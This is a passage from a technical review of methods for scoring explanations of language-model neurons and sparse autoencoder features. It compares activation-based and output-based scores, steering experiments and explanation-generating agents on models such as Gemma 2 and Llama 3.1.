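The third ranking used only activations and still succeeded, so on these tasks, knowing when neurons are active helped to find those that affect the answer. Some of the failure must therefore come from inaccurate explanations, and the rest from the difference between activations and effects. The comparison slightly exaggerates the role of inaccurate explanations, because the activation ranking had access to the test inputs and GPT-4 did not.

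### Ablation scoring

Bills and colleagues had already tested simulated activations inside the model with their ablation score, which Atkinson and Feucht write as

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}.$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$, $n$ is the neuron's value, $s(x)$ is the simulated activations and $\mu$ is the neuron's average. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence that compares each of two distributions with their midpoint. If fixing the neuron at its average shifts the output by 0.020 and using the simulated activations shifts it by 0.005, the score is 0.75. The score is 1 for perfect simulation and 0 for simulation that does no better than the average.

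According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for the ablation score and mostly used correlation because ablation was resource-intensive. This is compatible with the later audit because ablation scoring tests something different. It checks only whether the predicted activations are accurate enough to keep the model working as before. The agreement between the two scores therefore suggests that correlation puts roughly the right weight on errors in the predicted activations, but it provides no evidence that the explanation predicts the feature's effects.

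### Input features and output features

Work on SAEs has since suggested that features differ in how closely their inputs and effects match. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text that the model reads, from output features, which mainly influence what it writes. To tell them apart, they start with the tokens that a feature's decoder direction appears to promote. They find these with the logit lens, which applies the model's last step, the conversion of activations into a score for each token, directly to an internal direction:

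$$\ell(f_i)=W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i).$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction, LN is the model's final normalisation and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ is the matrix that produces the token scores. Arad and colleagues keep the top 20 tokens, which we call $L$.

The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that belong to this set. If $T$ contains the top token from each of 20 to 100 activating sentences,

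$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{|\{t\in T: t\in L\}|}{|T|}.$$

The output score measures how far steering promotes the same tokens. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," once normally and once with the feature raised by ten times the largest activation of any feature at that point. Each run gets the value

$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p,$$

where $r$ and $p$ are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token from $L$, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score $S_{\text{out}}$ is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. For a token near the top of a large vocabulary the bracket is almost 1, so the output score is roughly the probability that steering adds to one of the feature's tokens.

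Two features of Gemma 2 2B show the contrast:

| | Layer 8, no. 9508 | Layer 22, no. 8827 |
|---|---|---|
| Top logit-lens tokens | forms of "primary" | forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Moderate steering | a teacher "responsible for teaching her son" | a girl in the crowd, "her hair a mess" |
| Strong steering | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

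The first feature activates on the word "primary". Strong steering makes the model continue as if it had just read that word, so it writes "school". The second feature activates on other words but makes the model write about hair.

Neither score involves a written explanation. The input score can be zero for a feature that is easy to explain if the tokens that activate it differ from those it promotes. For example, a feature might activate on full stops and promote capitalised words. These scores therefore can't replace fuzzing or intervention scoring, although their names make them easy to confuse with input-based and output-based scores of explanations.

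Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. The last third had the opposite pattern, and both scores were low in the layers in between. Few features scored highly on both.

One feature in layer 18 activates on "contact" and has an input score of 0.87 but an output score of 0.22. Steering it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. For features with high input scores, steering often produced words that commonly appear with the top logit-lens token. The explanation "the word 'contact'" would do badly if a scorer expected the steered text to be full of that word, but a reader who asked what usually follows "contact" might predict the effect quite well. Some of the gap between input-based and output-based scores may therefore come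 from how the scorer uses the explanation.

### Which features steer well

Features with high output scores steered better. Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts per feature and counted how many of the feature's 20 logit-lens tokens appeared in each. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all features and 1.1 to 1.4 over those with output scores of at least 0.9. Dropping the same number of features at random made no difference. Choosing late layers alone did not explain the gain, since the average in those layers was about 0.8 before filtering and 1.1 to 1.4 after it.

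Some improvement was inevitable here, since the output score and the token count use the same 20 tokens. A better test is AxBench, a benchmark that pairs each feature with a written concept and rates whether the steered text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction. The results for a chat version of Gemma 2 9B combine the three ratings in a harmonic mean:

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
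|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The gain over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They describe the improvement as two to three times because they compare with the lower results that AxBench originally reported for SAEs, 0.191 and 0.140. The score is about 1.07 when the model is simply asked to include the concept.

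Every feature in the benchmark came with a written concept, but steering produced that concept less well when the feature had a low output score, which is why filtering helped. The written concept alone is therefore a poor guide to whether steering a feature will produce it.

### Reading effects from the weights

It is possible to estimate both what a feature recognises and what it promotes without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of directions, the encoder direction $w_i$ that reads from the model's activations and the decoder direction $d_i$ that writes to them. They compare the first with the numbers that represent each input token, $W_E$, and the second with the numbers that score each output token, $W_U$:

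$$l_E=w_i W_E^{\top},\qquad l_U=\mathrm{FinalNorm}(d_i)\,W_U .$$

The tokens with the highest values in $l_E$ should activate the feature, and the feature should promote those with the highest values in $l_U$. Some explanation generators already use the top $l_U$ tokens as evidence.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if one of these lists concentrates on a few closely related tokens. About a quarter of Gemma 2's features were semantic on the output side, mostly in early and late layers, though this share depends on cut-offs that they set at the median of one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers were semantic on the output side, but over half of those in the last layer were. On the input side, the share was high in the first layers and almost zero after the first third of the model.

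The two models differ because Gemma uses the same table to embed input tokens and score output tokens, whereas Llama uses separate tables. This matters for Arad and colleagues' input score, which compares a feature's activating tokens with a list from the output side. The shared table makes this comparison work for early features in Gemma, but in Llama it would probably give low scores even to early features that clearly respond to particular tokens. Applying their classification to models with separate tables may therefore require the encoder-side list.

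Liu and Deng checked the lists against real behaviour by setting features to zero on the passages that activated them most and measuring the change in the score of the top promoted token. They compared each semantic feature with a non-semantic one that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of the same length. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. A fall of 0.8 cuts a token's odds by slightly more than half if the other scores stay the same.

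Other features affect which earlier tokens the model draws information from. In an attention layer, each token produces a query, and the model selects among earlier tokens by comparing the query with their keys. Liu and Deng identified features that should strongly shape a query or make a position attract attention, and again set them to zero. The median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of a matched feature for queries, and 9 to 37 times for keys. Such a feature can have a definite function without promoting any fixed set of words, because its effect on the output depends on the information at the attended position, so "promotes words about X" would be the wrong kind of explanation for it.

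### Steering a feature also pushes its neighbours

Pushing one feature by $\alpha$ also moves the activations by about $\alpha c$ along another feature's decoder direction, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the two directions (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular). In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found signs that this matters in practice. They measured how far they had to push each feature to raise a chat model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. Features with many similar directions in the dictionary tended to need a smaller push.

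The rank correlation between the density of a feature's neighbourhood and the push it needed was -0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, -0.29 in the same layer of the 2B model, and about -0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. Near the end of the 2B model it was indistinguishable from zero, and in Qwen3 8B there was no relation among the features that responded. The study covers only refusals, and its keyword test missed 42.5% of them, so the figures are rough.

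In the 9B model, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features, which supports the idea that neighbours contribute to the effect. The features under study in that dictionary had an average similarity of 0.4 with their nearest neighbour, so a push of 10 on one feature would also push its nearest neighbour by about 4. An explanation might therefore get a high intervention score because it describes the combined effect of a group of features. Repeating the experiment with each of the nearest neighbours would show whether the effect is specific to the feature.

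Khan and colleagues also show that a feature can be active on a type of text yet have little effect on the model's output when steered. For layer 20 of the 9B model, they selected 300 features that were more often active on unsafe requests than on neutral text. Only 75 of them met a small minimum for how much steering shifted the model's next-token probabilities.

### Does strong steering leave normal operation?

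Steering can push a feature far above any value it takes on real text, and the model's behaviour at those values may reveal little about what the feature normally does. The endless "hair" and "school" are extreme cases. Khan and colleagues had to discard about 24% of their layer 20 outputs because the text collapsed into a few tokens, repeated itself or became incoherent. The effect can also change with steering strength, as it did for the "primary" feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises the same concern, that at some strengths the output may not change as the feature's activations and description suggest.

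Matching the KL divergence only partly addresses this objection. It limits how far the output moves on average, but one feature may reach the target divergence at an ordinary activation value and another only at many times its natural maximum. Reporting the steering strength as a multiple of the feature's largest recorded activation would help tell these cases apart.

Intervention strength alone cannot explain the high scores of real features, because pushing random directions hard did not produce effects that the generator could describe. Even so, real features had their largest lead over random directions under the strongest interventions, where the objection about strength is most plausible.

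Other experiments avoid unnatural values. Setting a feature to zero removes only what it was contributing, and an interchange intervention uses a value that the neuron takes on another real input. The large effects that Liu and Deng measured by ablation therefore can't result from excessive steering. Paulo and colleagues also ran a zero-ablation version of their experiment. But after ablation, other features may supply the same information and hide the effect of removing one.

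### Do eight tokens show enough?

Short generations may miss effects that take time to appear. A feature that guides the structure of an argument, or that marks a position for later tokens to attend to, could matter a great deal without changing the theme of the next eight tokens. Longer continuations would not fully solve this in the set-up of Paulo and colleagues, because their explanation generator receives only changes in next-token probabilities and so has no evidence of delayed effects.

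Many features do act quickly. Liu and Deng found effects of semantic features in the next token, and the "reputation" feature was recognisable within the short continuations. Longer texts are also harder to interpret. Once a steered model has written "hair", it will tend to keep writing about it whether or not the feature is still active, so the later words partly reflect the model's response to its own text. One way to separate this response from the feature's own effect would be to alter the feature only while the model processes the prompt, then compare the continuations at several lengths.

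The scorer's prompt excludes some effects, however long the passage is. It is worded in terms of what the passage contains "an amplified amount of", which suits a feature that promotes a theme better than one that suppresses a theme, or one of the dense features that mainly change how confident the model is in its next token. A high intervention score is therefore fairly good evidence that an explanation describes something the feature does, but a low score may mean only that the feature acts later or in a way the prompt's wording cannot express.

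## Comparisons of explanation generators

Paulo and colleagues computed fuzzing scores and intervention scores for different explanations, so their results can't show whether an explanation that predicts a feature's activations also predicts its effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) produced several explanations for each of about 12,000 features and tested how well each explanation predicted both. The generator received different evidence for each of a feature's explanations, and the kind of evidence that did best on one test often did worst on the other.

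### Three kinds of evidence

Most of the features came from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small. Some of these SAEs read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Others read the output of a layer's MLP, the part that contains its neurons. The remaining features were neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations.

The usual method, MaxAct, gives the generator the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Most of the MaxAct explanations came from Neuronpedia, which gives the generator five passages.

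VocabProj scores every token in the vocabulary without using any text. It applies the logit lens, $w = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$, as Arad and colleagues did. The generator then looks for a common theme in the 50 tokens with the highest values in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest.

TokenChange runs the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, once normally and once with the feature fixed at a high value. It averages the change in each token's score over all positions and prompts, then gives the generator the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. VocabProj covers only the feature's direct effect on the output, while TokenChange also includes its effects through later layers.

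The two output-based methods need far less computation than MaxAct. For all the MLP features of Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated that MaxAct needs about 140 times as much as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange, even with a small corpus of 25,000 sequences.

### Two tests of every explanation

For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the explanation and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. A sentence's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens. The explanation passes if the first five sentences have a higher average score than the unrelated five.

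The output test is the multiple-choice test that *SAEExplainer* later borrowed. The model continues each of three openings, such as "I think", by up to 25 tokens, once for each of four fixed values of the feature. Two of the values are positive and two are negative, and they correspond to KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. This produces 12 texts per feature. The judge has to pick the target feature's set from three such sets, so the chance level is one in three.

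Like the output test, the input test tends to pass explanations that are too broad, because the sentences it uses for comparison are unrelated to the explanation. "The word 'key'" would probably pass for the invented feature, since one sentence about musical keys among the five would be enough.

The chance level of the input test depends on how often the neuron or feature activates. A neuron is non-zero on almost any text, so an unrelated explanation would pass about half the time. For an SAE feature with a density of 0.1%, ten sentences of 20 tokens contain an activation 18% of the time, so an unrelated explanation would pass about 9% of the time. Input scores are therefore comparable between explanations of the same features, but not between neurons and SAE features.

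### Where the ranking reverses

The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed each test. The 95% margins are mostly between 2 and 3 points either way.

| Features | Input: MaxAct | Input: VocabProj | Input: TokenChange | Output: MaxAct | Output: VocabProj | Output: TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
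| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 |

MaxAct is ahead on the input test in every row, usually by a wide margin. On the output test, the better of the two output-based methods clearly beats it for both kinds of Gemma feature and for the Llama neurons. This reversal is not clear for residual-stream features in Llama and GPT-2, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe it as holding for all models and feature types. In Llama, MaxAct does as well as TokenChange on these features and beats VocabProj by more than seven points. In GPT-2, all three methods are within about a point of one another.

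Some of the reversal is unsurprising, because TokenChange gives the generator a list of the tokens that become more likely when the feature is high, and the output test asks a judge to recognise text written with the feature high. This advantage sometimes disappears, which is more surprising.

The output scores are also raised by chance, since a guess is right a third of the time. If the judge recognises the right set for a share $k$ of features and guesses for the rest, the score is $k+(1-k)/3$. The 49.2% for MaxAct on Gemma's residual stream then corresponds to recognising the right set for 24% of features, and the 56.5% for VocabProj to 35%. For MaxAct on Gemma's MLP features, the share is under 3%, so those explanations gave the judge almost no help.

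Part of the problem may be that some features have effects that are hard to see. Scores for MLP features were low whatever the evidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP changes the residual stream only gradually, which would make its features harder to steer.

### Combining the evidence

If each kind of evidence covers one side of a feature, a generator given both should do well on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of combining all three methods. In the "raw" version, the generator receives the passages and both token lists and writes one new explanation. In the "joined" version, the three methods' explanations are placed one after another.

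| Features | Input: best single method | Input: raw | Input: joined | Output: best single method | Output: raw | Output: joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 56.6 | 66.6 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 50.4 | 55.7 | 31.6 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 30.3 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat, neurons | 85.6 | 86.2 | 84.9 | 45.8 | 41.8 | 44.6 |

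For Gemma, the raw combination beats each method used alone on both tests, so there is no necessary trade-off between describing when a feature is active and describing what it does. For the Llama neurons, though, VocabProj alone still scores best on the output test.

The format also creates a smaller reversal, with raw combinations scoring better on input and joined ones better on output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that long explanations help the sentence writer and concise ones help the judge. That is hard to reconcile with the result, since the joined format puts three explanations in a row and is usually longer than the single raw one. A simpler possibility is that the joined format always keeps a separate statement of what the feature promotes. The judge can match this statement to the steered text, but it may lead the sentence writer to write about the feature's effects.

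Another odd result is that adding lists of promoted tokens improved explanations of inputs, raising the input score for GPT-2's residual-stream features from 44.4% to 60.4%. The tokens may help the generator choose between several interpretations of the same five passages. But the combined version also used a different prompt, with instructions to describe both triggers and effects in one or two sentences, so some of the gain may come from the prompt.

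### What the two kinds of explanation have in common

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj explanations of 100 Gemma features by hand, considering only explanations that passed both tests.

| Relation | Share | From the strongest passages | From the vocabulary projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and fantasy | Storytelling themes, especially drama and horror |
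| Two aspects that fit together | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| The output side is more general | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| No clear relation | 13% | Notable places, organisations and events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

The second example shows why one explanation may not be enough. According to the team's blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, the feature is most active on words like "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and it promotes words like "day", "week" and "year". It seems to help the model complete phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day". A reader who knew only about the political events would do well on detection but have little chance of recognising the steered text.

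The 41% probably overstates how often the two sides agree across all features. An explanation is more likely to pass both tests if it describes both sides, so the selection favours similar pairs.

Output-based evidence can also produce explanations for features that have no activating examples for MaxAct to use. In some of the Gemma dictionaries, up to 29% of features never activated on Neuronpedia's text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and built 1,600 prompts for each from its VocabProj and TokenChange results. Among the residual-stream features, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9% of the MLP features. Most of these successes came from a single listed token at the start of a text, and only 12% came from sentences a model wrote from the explanations. The token lists were therefore more useful than the explanations for finding activating inputs. A comparison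 with random tokens would show how much the lists contributed.

### Limits of the comparison

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test fairly noisy and found that explanations from the output-based methods and the combinations depend on the wording of the prompt. Both output-based methods describe a feature through a list of tokens, so they may struggle with a feature that tracks, for example, position in a text. They also ignored the difference between promoting a concept and suppressing it. Half of the texts in the output test come from negative values of the feature, and in the published examples these texts are mostly unrelated to the explanation.

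Six graduate students rated explanations of 100 features as a check on the automated tests. As in those tests, MaxAct scored higher than VocabProj on inputs, VocabProj scored higher on effects, and the raw combination scored highest on both. VocabProj did slightly worse on effects than in the automated test, perhaps because people find it hard to spot a small change across a dozen texts. The ratings may have favoured MaxAct on inputs, because the raters compared its explanations with the same data that had produced them.

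### Strongest passages or the whole range

Changing which passages the generator sees can reverse rankings even among input-based scores. Paulo and colleagues drew these passages from different parts of each feature's range of activation strengths and compared the median scores over more than 500 test features.

| Passages shown to the generator | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
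| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each band of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Strongest passages only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Explanations written from only the most strongly activating passages score lowest on fuzzing and detection but highest on embedding. These differences are small compared with the variation between features. For fuzzing, the middle half of scores runs from 0.69 to 0.87 when the passages come from every activation band, and from 0.64 to 0.83 when they come only from the strongest.

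Paulo and colleagues found that these narrower explanations reject inactive passages better but miss more weak activations. Fuzzing and detection require a yes or no for each passage, so every missed activation counts as an error. The embedding score is an AUC, so a weakly activating passage only has to resemble the explanation more than inactive passages do. This may be why narrow explanations lose less on the embedding score. A short phrase about one topic is also probably a better search query than a long list of possibilities.

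The same change of evidence can help one feature a great deal and ruin the explanation of another. Paulo and colleagues give an example of each:

| Feature | Evidence | Explanation, in brief | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Strongest passages | The concept of a buffer that separates or protects | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer | Whole range | Buffers, zones and cushions, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
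| Food | Strongest passages | Food, or events with food, often mentioning leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The buffer feature responds to a group of similar-looking words, but only the oldest dictionary sense appears among its strongest passages. "Buff" and the television character appear in the weaker ones. For the food feature, the weaker passages seem to have hidden the theme, and the generator instead described grammar that occurs in nearly all English text.

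No single sampling rule suits both features. A researcher could generate an explanation from each kind of evidence and keep the one that scores better, which is practical when scoring takes little compute. But the choice would then depend on which score the researcher used. In the buffer example, testing on only the strongest passages would have hidden the weakness of the narrow explanation.

### Explanations written by people

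Human explanations provide another reversal. Paulo and colleagues had people explain 100 features and scored the results alongside explanations from three language models.

| Explanation by | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
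| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

People are level with the two larger models on fuzzing and detection, but they lead by 0.06 on simulation, twice the gap between Llama 8B and Llama 70B. A study would therefore find that models had caught up with people at this task if it used only fuzzing and detection, but not if it used only simulation.

People may have been better at specifying exactly which tokens activate a feature, and simulation scoring rewards this most. The result needs replication because it covers few features and models much weaker than today's. Paulo and colleagues tuned their prompts for Llama, not Claude, so Claude might do better than the near tie between them suggests.

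### Four qualities of an explanation

A single score can't show what is wrong with an explanation, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) grades each explanation separately on four qualities, three based on the feature's activations and one on its effects.

**Clarity** asks whether someone could use the explanation to activate the feature. A language model writes texts from the explanation, and the score compares the feature's activations on these with its activations on random natural text. In terms of the AUC for separating the two kinds of text, it is

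$$\text{clarity}=|2\,\text{AUC}-1| .$$

**Responsiveness** uses the same formula on natural text. A model rates whether passages from different activation levels express the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the score leaves out the middle group.

**Purity** is the feature's average precision as a detector of the concept on those rated passages. It is low if many of the feature's strongest activations are unrelated to the explanation.

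**Faithfulness** measures steering. A model counts how often the concept appears in text generated with the feature multiplied by various factors. If $R_0$ is the share of texts with the concept when the feature is zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any factor, then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}.$$

If the concept appears in 5% of texts with the feature at zero and in 24% at the best factor, the score is 0.2. Because the score uses the best factor, random variation tends to raise it. The measure also gives no credit to a feature that suppresses its concept, as Puri and colleagues acknowledge.

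One of their examples is a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", with the explanation "belt". The natural passages that activate the feature most strongly contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high. Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts produces sentences about clothing, which don't activate the feature. A low clarity score can thus reveal that an explanation is too broad even when it scores well on natural text.

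Puri and colleagues then varied the generator and the evidence it received, using 1,000 SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. "Projection" in the last row means the feature's top tokens under the logit lens.

| Change | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 20 worked examples in the prompt | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.70 → 0.73 | 0.17 → 0.16 |
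| From 5 to 50 activating passages | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| From marked tokens to numerical activations | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.17 |
| From Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o as generator | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.73 | 0.15 → 0.17 |
| From strongest passages to projection | 0.57 → 0.38 | 0.78 → 0.65 | 0.69 → 0.61 | 0.21 → 0.29 |

The first four changes improve all three activation-based qualities but barely change faithfulness. Only evidence about the output raises faithfulness noticeably, and it lowers the other three. This result, from a different output-based test, independently supports the reversal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in Gemma.

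Small differences in faithfulness mean little, however. Several of the comparisons include what appears to be the same default set-up. Its clarity (0.57), responsiveness (0.78) and purity (0.69) are the same each time, but its faithfulness ranges from 0.16 to 0.21. The gain of 0.08 from projection is only slightly larger than this spread of 0.05.

The three activation-based qualities can also rank explanations differently. Puri and colleagues tested explanations built with TF-IDF, a standard method that picks out words that are unusually frequent in the activating passages. These explanations scored higher than Neuronpedia's on responsiveness (0.72 versus 0.67) but lower on purity (0.53 versus 0.60).

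### Generators tuned to one score

The comparisons so far varied the evidence given to the generator and then scored the explanations. Some newer generators are trained on a score or use one to choose between explanations, so we can test whether improving one score improves the others.

The research lab Transluce wrote several explanations for each neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one with the best simulation score. In tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, these explanations scored 89.8% on input, compared with 85.6% for ordinary MaxAct explanations. On output they scored 39.0%, compared with 36.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Puri and colleagues examined explanations from the same collection and found many with high simulation scores but low purity. The top 10% by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample,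 and their purity was worse. Selecting explanations by simulation score thus did little to improve how well they predicted a neuron's effects, and it did not improve all the activation-based qualities.

*SAEExplainer* trains the generator itself, which is a chat version of the model under study. The researchers insert the feature's decoder direction into the generator's activations, at a placeholder in the prompt, instead of giving it passages. They first train it to reproduce Neuronpedia's explanations. It then writes several candidate explanations for each new feature, and another model writes texts from each candidate. A candidate's reward is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. The researchers then train the generator, in two rounds, to prefer high-reward candidates to plausible ones with lower rewards.

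The reward depends only on inputs, and most of the gain was in the input score. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the first round raised the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5. The published percentages are in steps of a third of a point, which suggests about 300 features per layer, so a 5-point gain on its own could be due to chance.

Comparisons with other generators are more encouraging. On the output test, the trained generator's explanations scored 1 to 8 points higher than Neuronpedia's explanations from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five of six layers. Training may not be the only reason, since the trained generator received the direction that determines the feature's effect, while the other two worked from passages. The benefit also depended on depth. In Gemma 2 9B, the input score stayed above 80% in the last third of the model, while the output score was lowest near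 the end.

Rewarding the highest activation also has a drawback, because an explanation can score well by describing one reliable trigger and missing the feature's other activations. For one feature, the trained generator wrote "titles of films that include the word 'Hates'". A list of invented film titles then raised the feature's activation to 12.4, about four times the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded. This is strong evidence that the explanation names a trigger, but it doesn't show how much of the feature's ordinary activity involves film titles. Running detection on passages from the whole range of activation strengths would test this.

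Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also train a generator on decoder directions, but with Neuronpedia's explanations as the only target. They grade it by how often a judge finds its explanations agree with Neuronpedia's. The best version, built on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, agreed for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. Agreement was much lower in late layers. In layer 53, it was 20% to 46% with the smallest training set.

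This measure can't show whether the explanations predict the features' effects. It could even count a correct description of an effect as an error, because Neuronpedia's explanations are based on the passages that activate a feature. Arad and colleagues found that late-layer features in Gemma 2 more often have effects that differ from their inputs, so some of the disagreement in late layers may come from correct descriptions of effects. Meng and colleagues note that agreement does not establish that an explanation is correct.

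### Agents that gather their own evidence

*Automating Interpretability with Agents* describes an agent for explaining features in Gemma 2 2B that can choose its own evidence, test a draft explanation and revise it. Its tools sample passages across the range of activation strengths, find similar-looking passages where the feature is inactive, steer the model and score drafts. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the explanations and did all the evaluation, so the scores may partly reflect a model's preference for its own phrasing.

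*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that writes three explanations of a feature instead of fitting its inputs and outputs into one. The first describes what activates the feature, the second describes what the feature promotes, and the third, called "functional", describes how the two are connected. DAFI revises whichever one fails its test, for up to ten rounds.

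Each part has its own score. The input score is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often texts that fit the explanation activate the feature, and how often closely related texts that don't fit it leave the feature inactive. Using related texts makes the test harder than using unrelated sentences. The output score is based on changes in token scores instead of generated text. It is the share of the total increase that belongs to tokens fitting the explanation, minus a penalty for tokens that fit the explanation but whose scores fell. If the increases total 10, fitting tokens account for 7 of that, and other fitting tokens fall by a total of 1, the output score is 0.6. A language model grades the functional part from 1 to 5.

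| Method | Input score | Output score | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, an earlier agent for inputs | 78.3% | – | 796,000 |
| TokenChange | – | 27.8% | 4,840 |
| DAFI | 91.4% | 66.7% | 758,000 |

DAFI made these gains on the scores it optimises. Its agent receives its results and keeps the explanation from its best round, whereas TokenChange produces one explanation without feedback, at less than a hundredth of the cost. DAFI's first drafts averaged 82.1% on the input score, so revision added about nine points. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with 87% of the original judge's pass-or-fail decisions on the output explanations, so the gains are unlikely to come from a quirk of that judge.

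Since DAFI writes separate explanations for a feature's input and output, improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other. Liu and colleagues compared the two explanations for 215 features where both had passed, and classed 29% of the pairs as equivalent. Another 64% had different but clearly linked meanings. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". The remaining 7% had no established connection.

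The boundary between the first two groups is a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues count a feature that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" as equivalent, but one that responds to legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "enacted" as different. A looser definition would move many pairs into the first group. Even so, their figure is not far from the 41% of pairs that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found to be similar using another method. In both studies, more than half of the features have effects on the output that the input explanation omits.

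Liu and colleagues also tested whether the paired explanations help on a task that DAFI does not optimise. Using 500 concepts from the AxBench steering benchmark, they had a language model read DAFI's explanations and scores and select features likely to steer well. Averaged over different numbers of selected features, steering scores were 23% higher than without selection and 31% higher than when features were selected by the output score of Arad and colleagues. Selecting by output score therefore did slightly worse than not selecting, although it had helped considerably in Gemma 2 9B. The new test used the 2B model, so how well either selection method works may depend on the model.

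## Comparisons of dictionaries

Researchers compare explanation generators by running them on the same features. They also compare dictionaries by running one generator and one scorer on features from each, and treat the dictionary with the highest average score as the most interpretable.

### One grade for a whole dictionary

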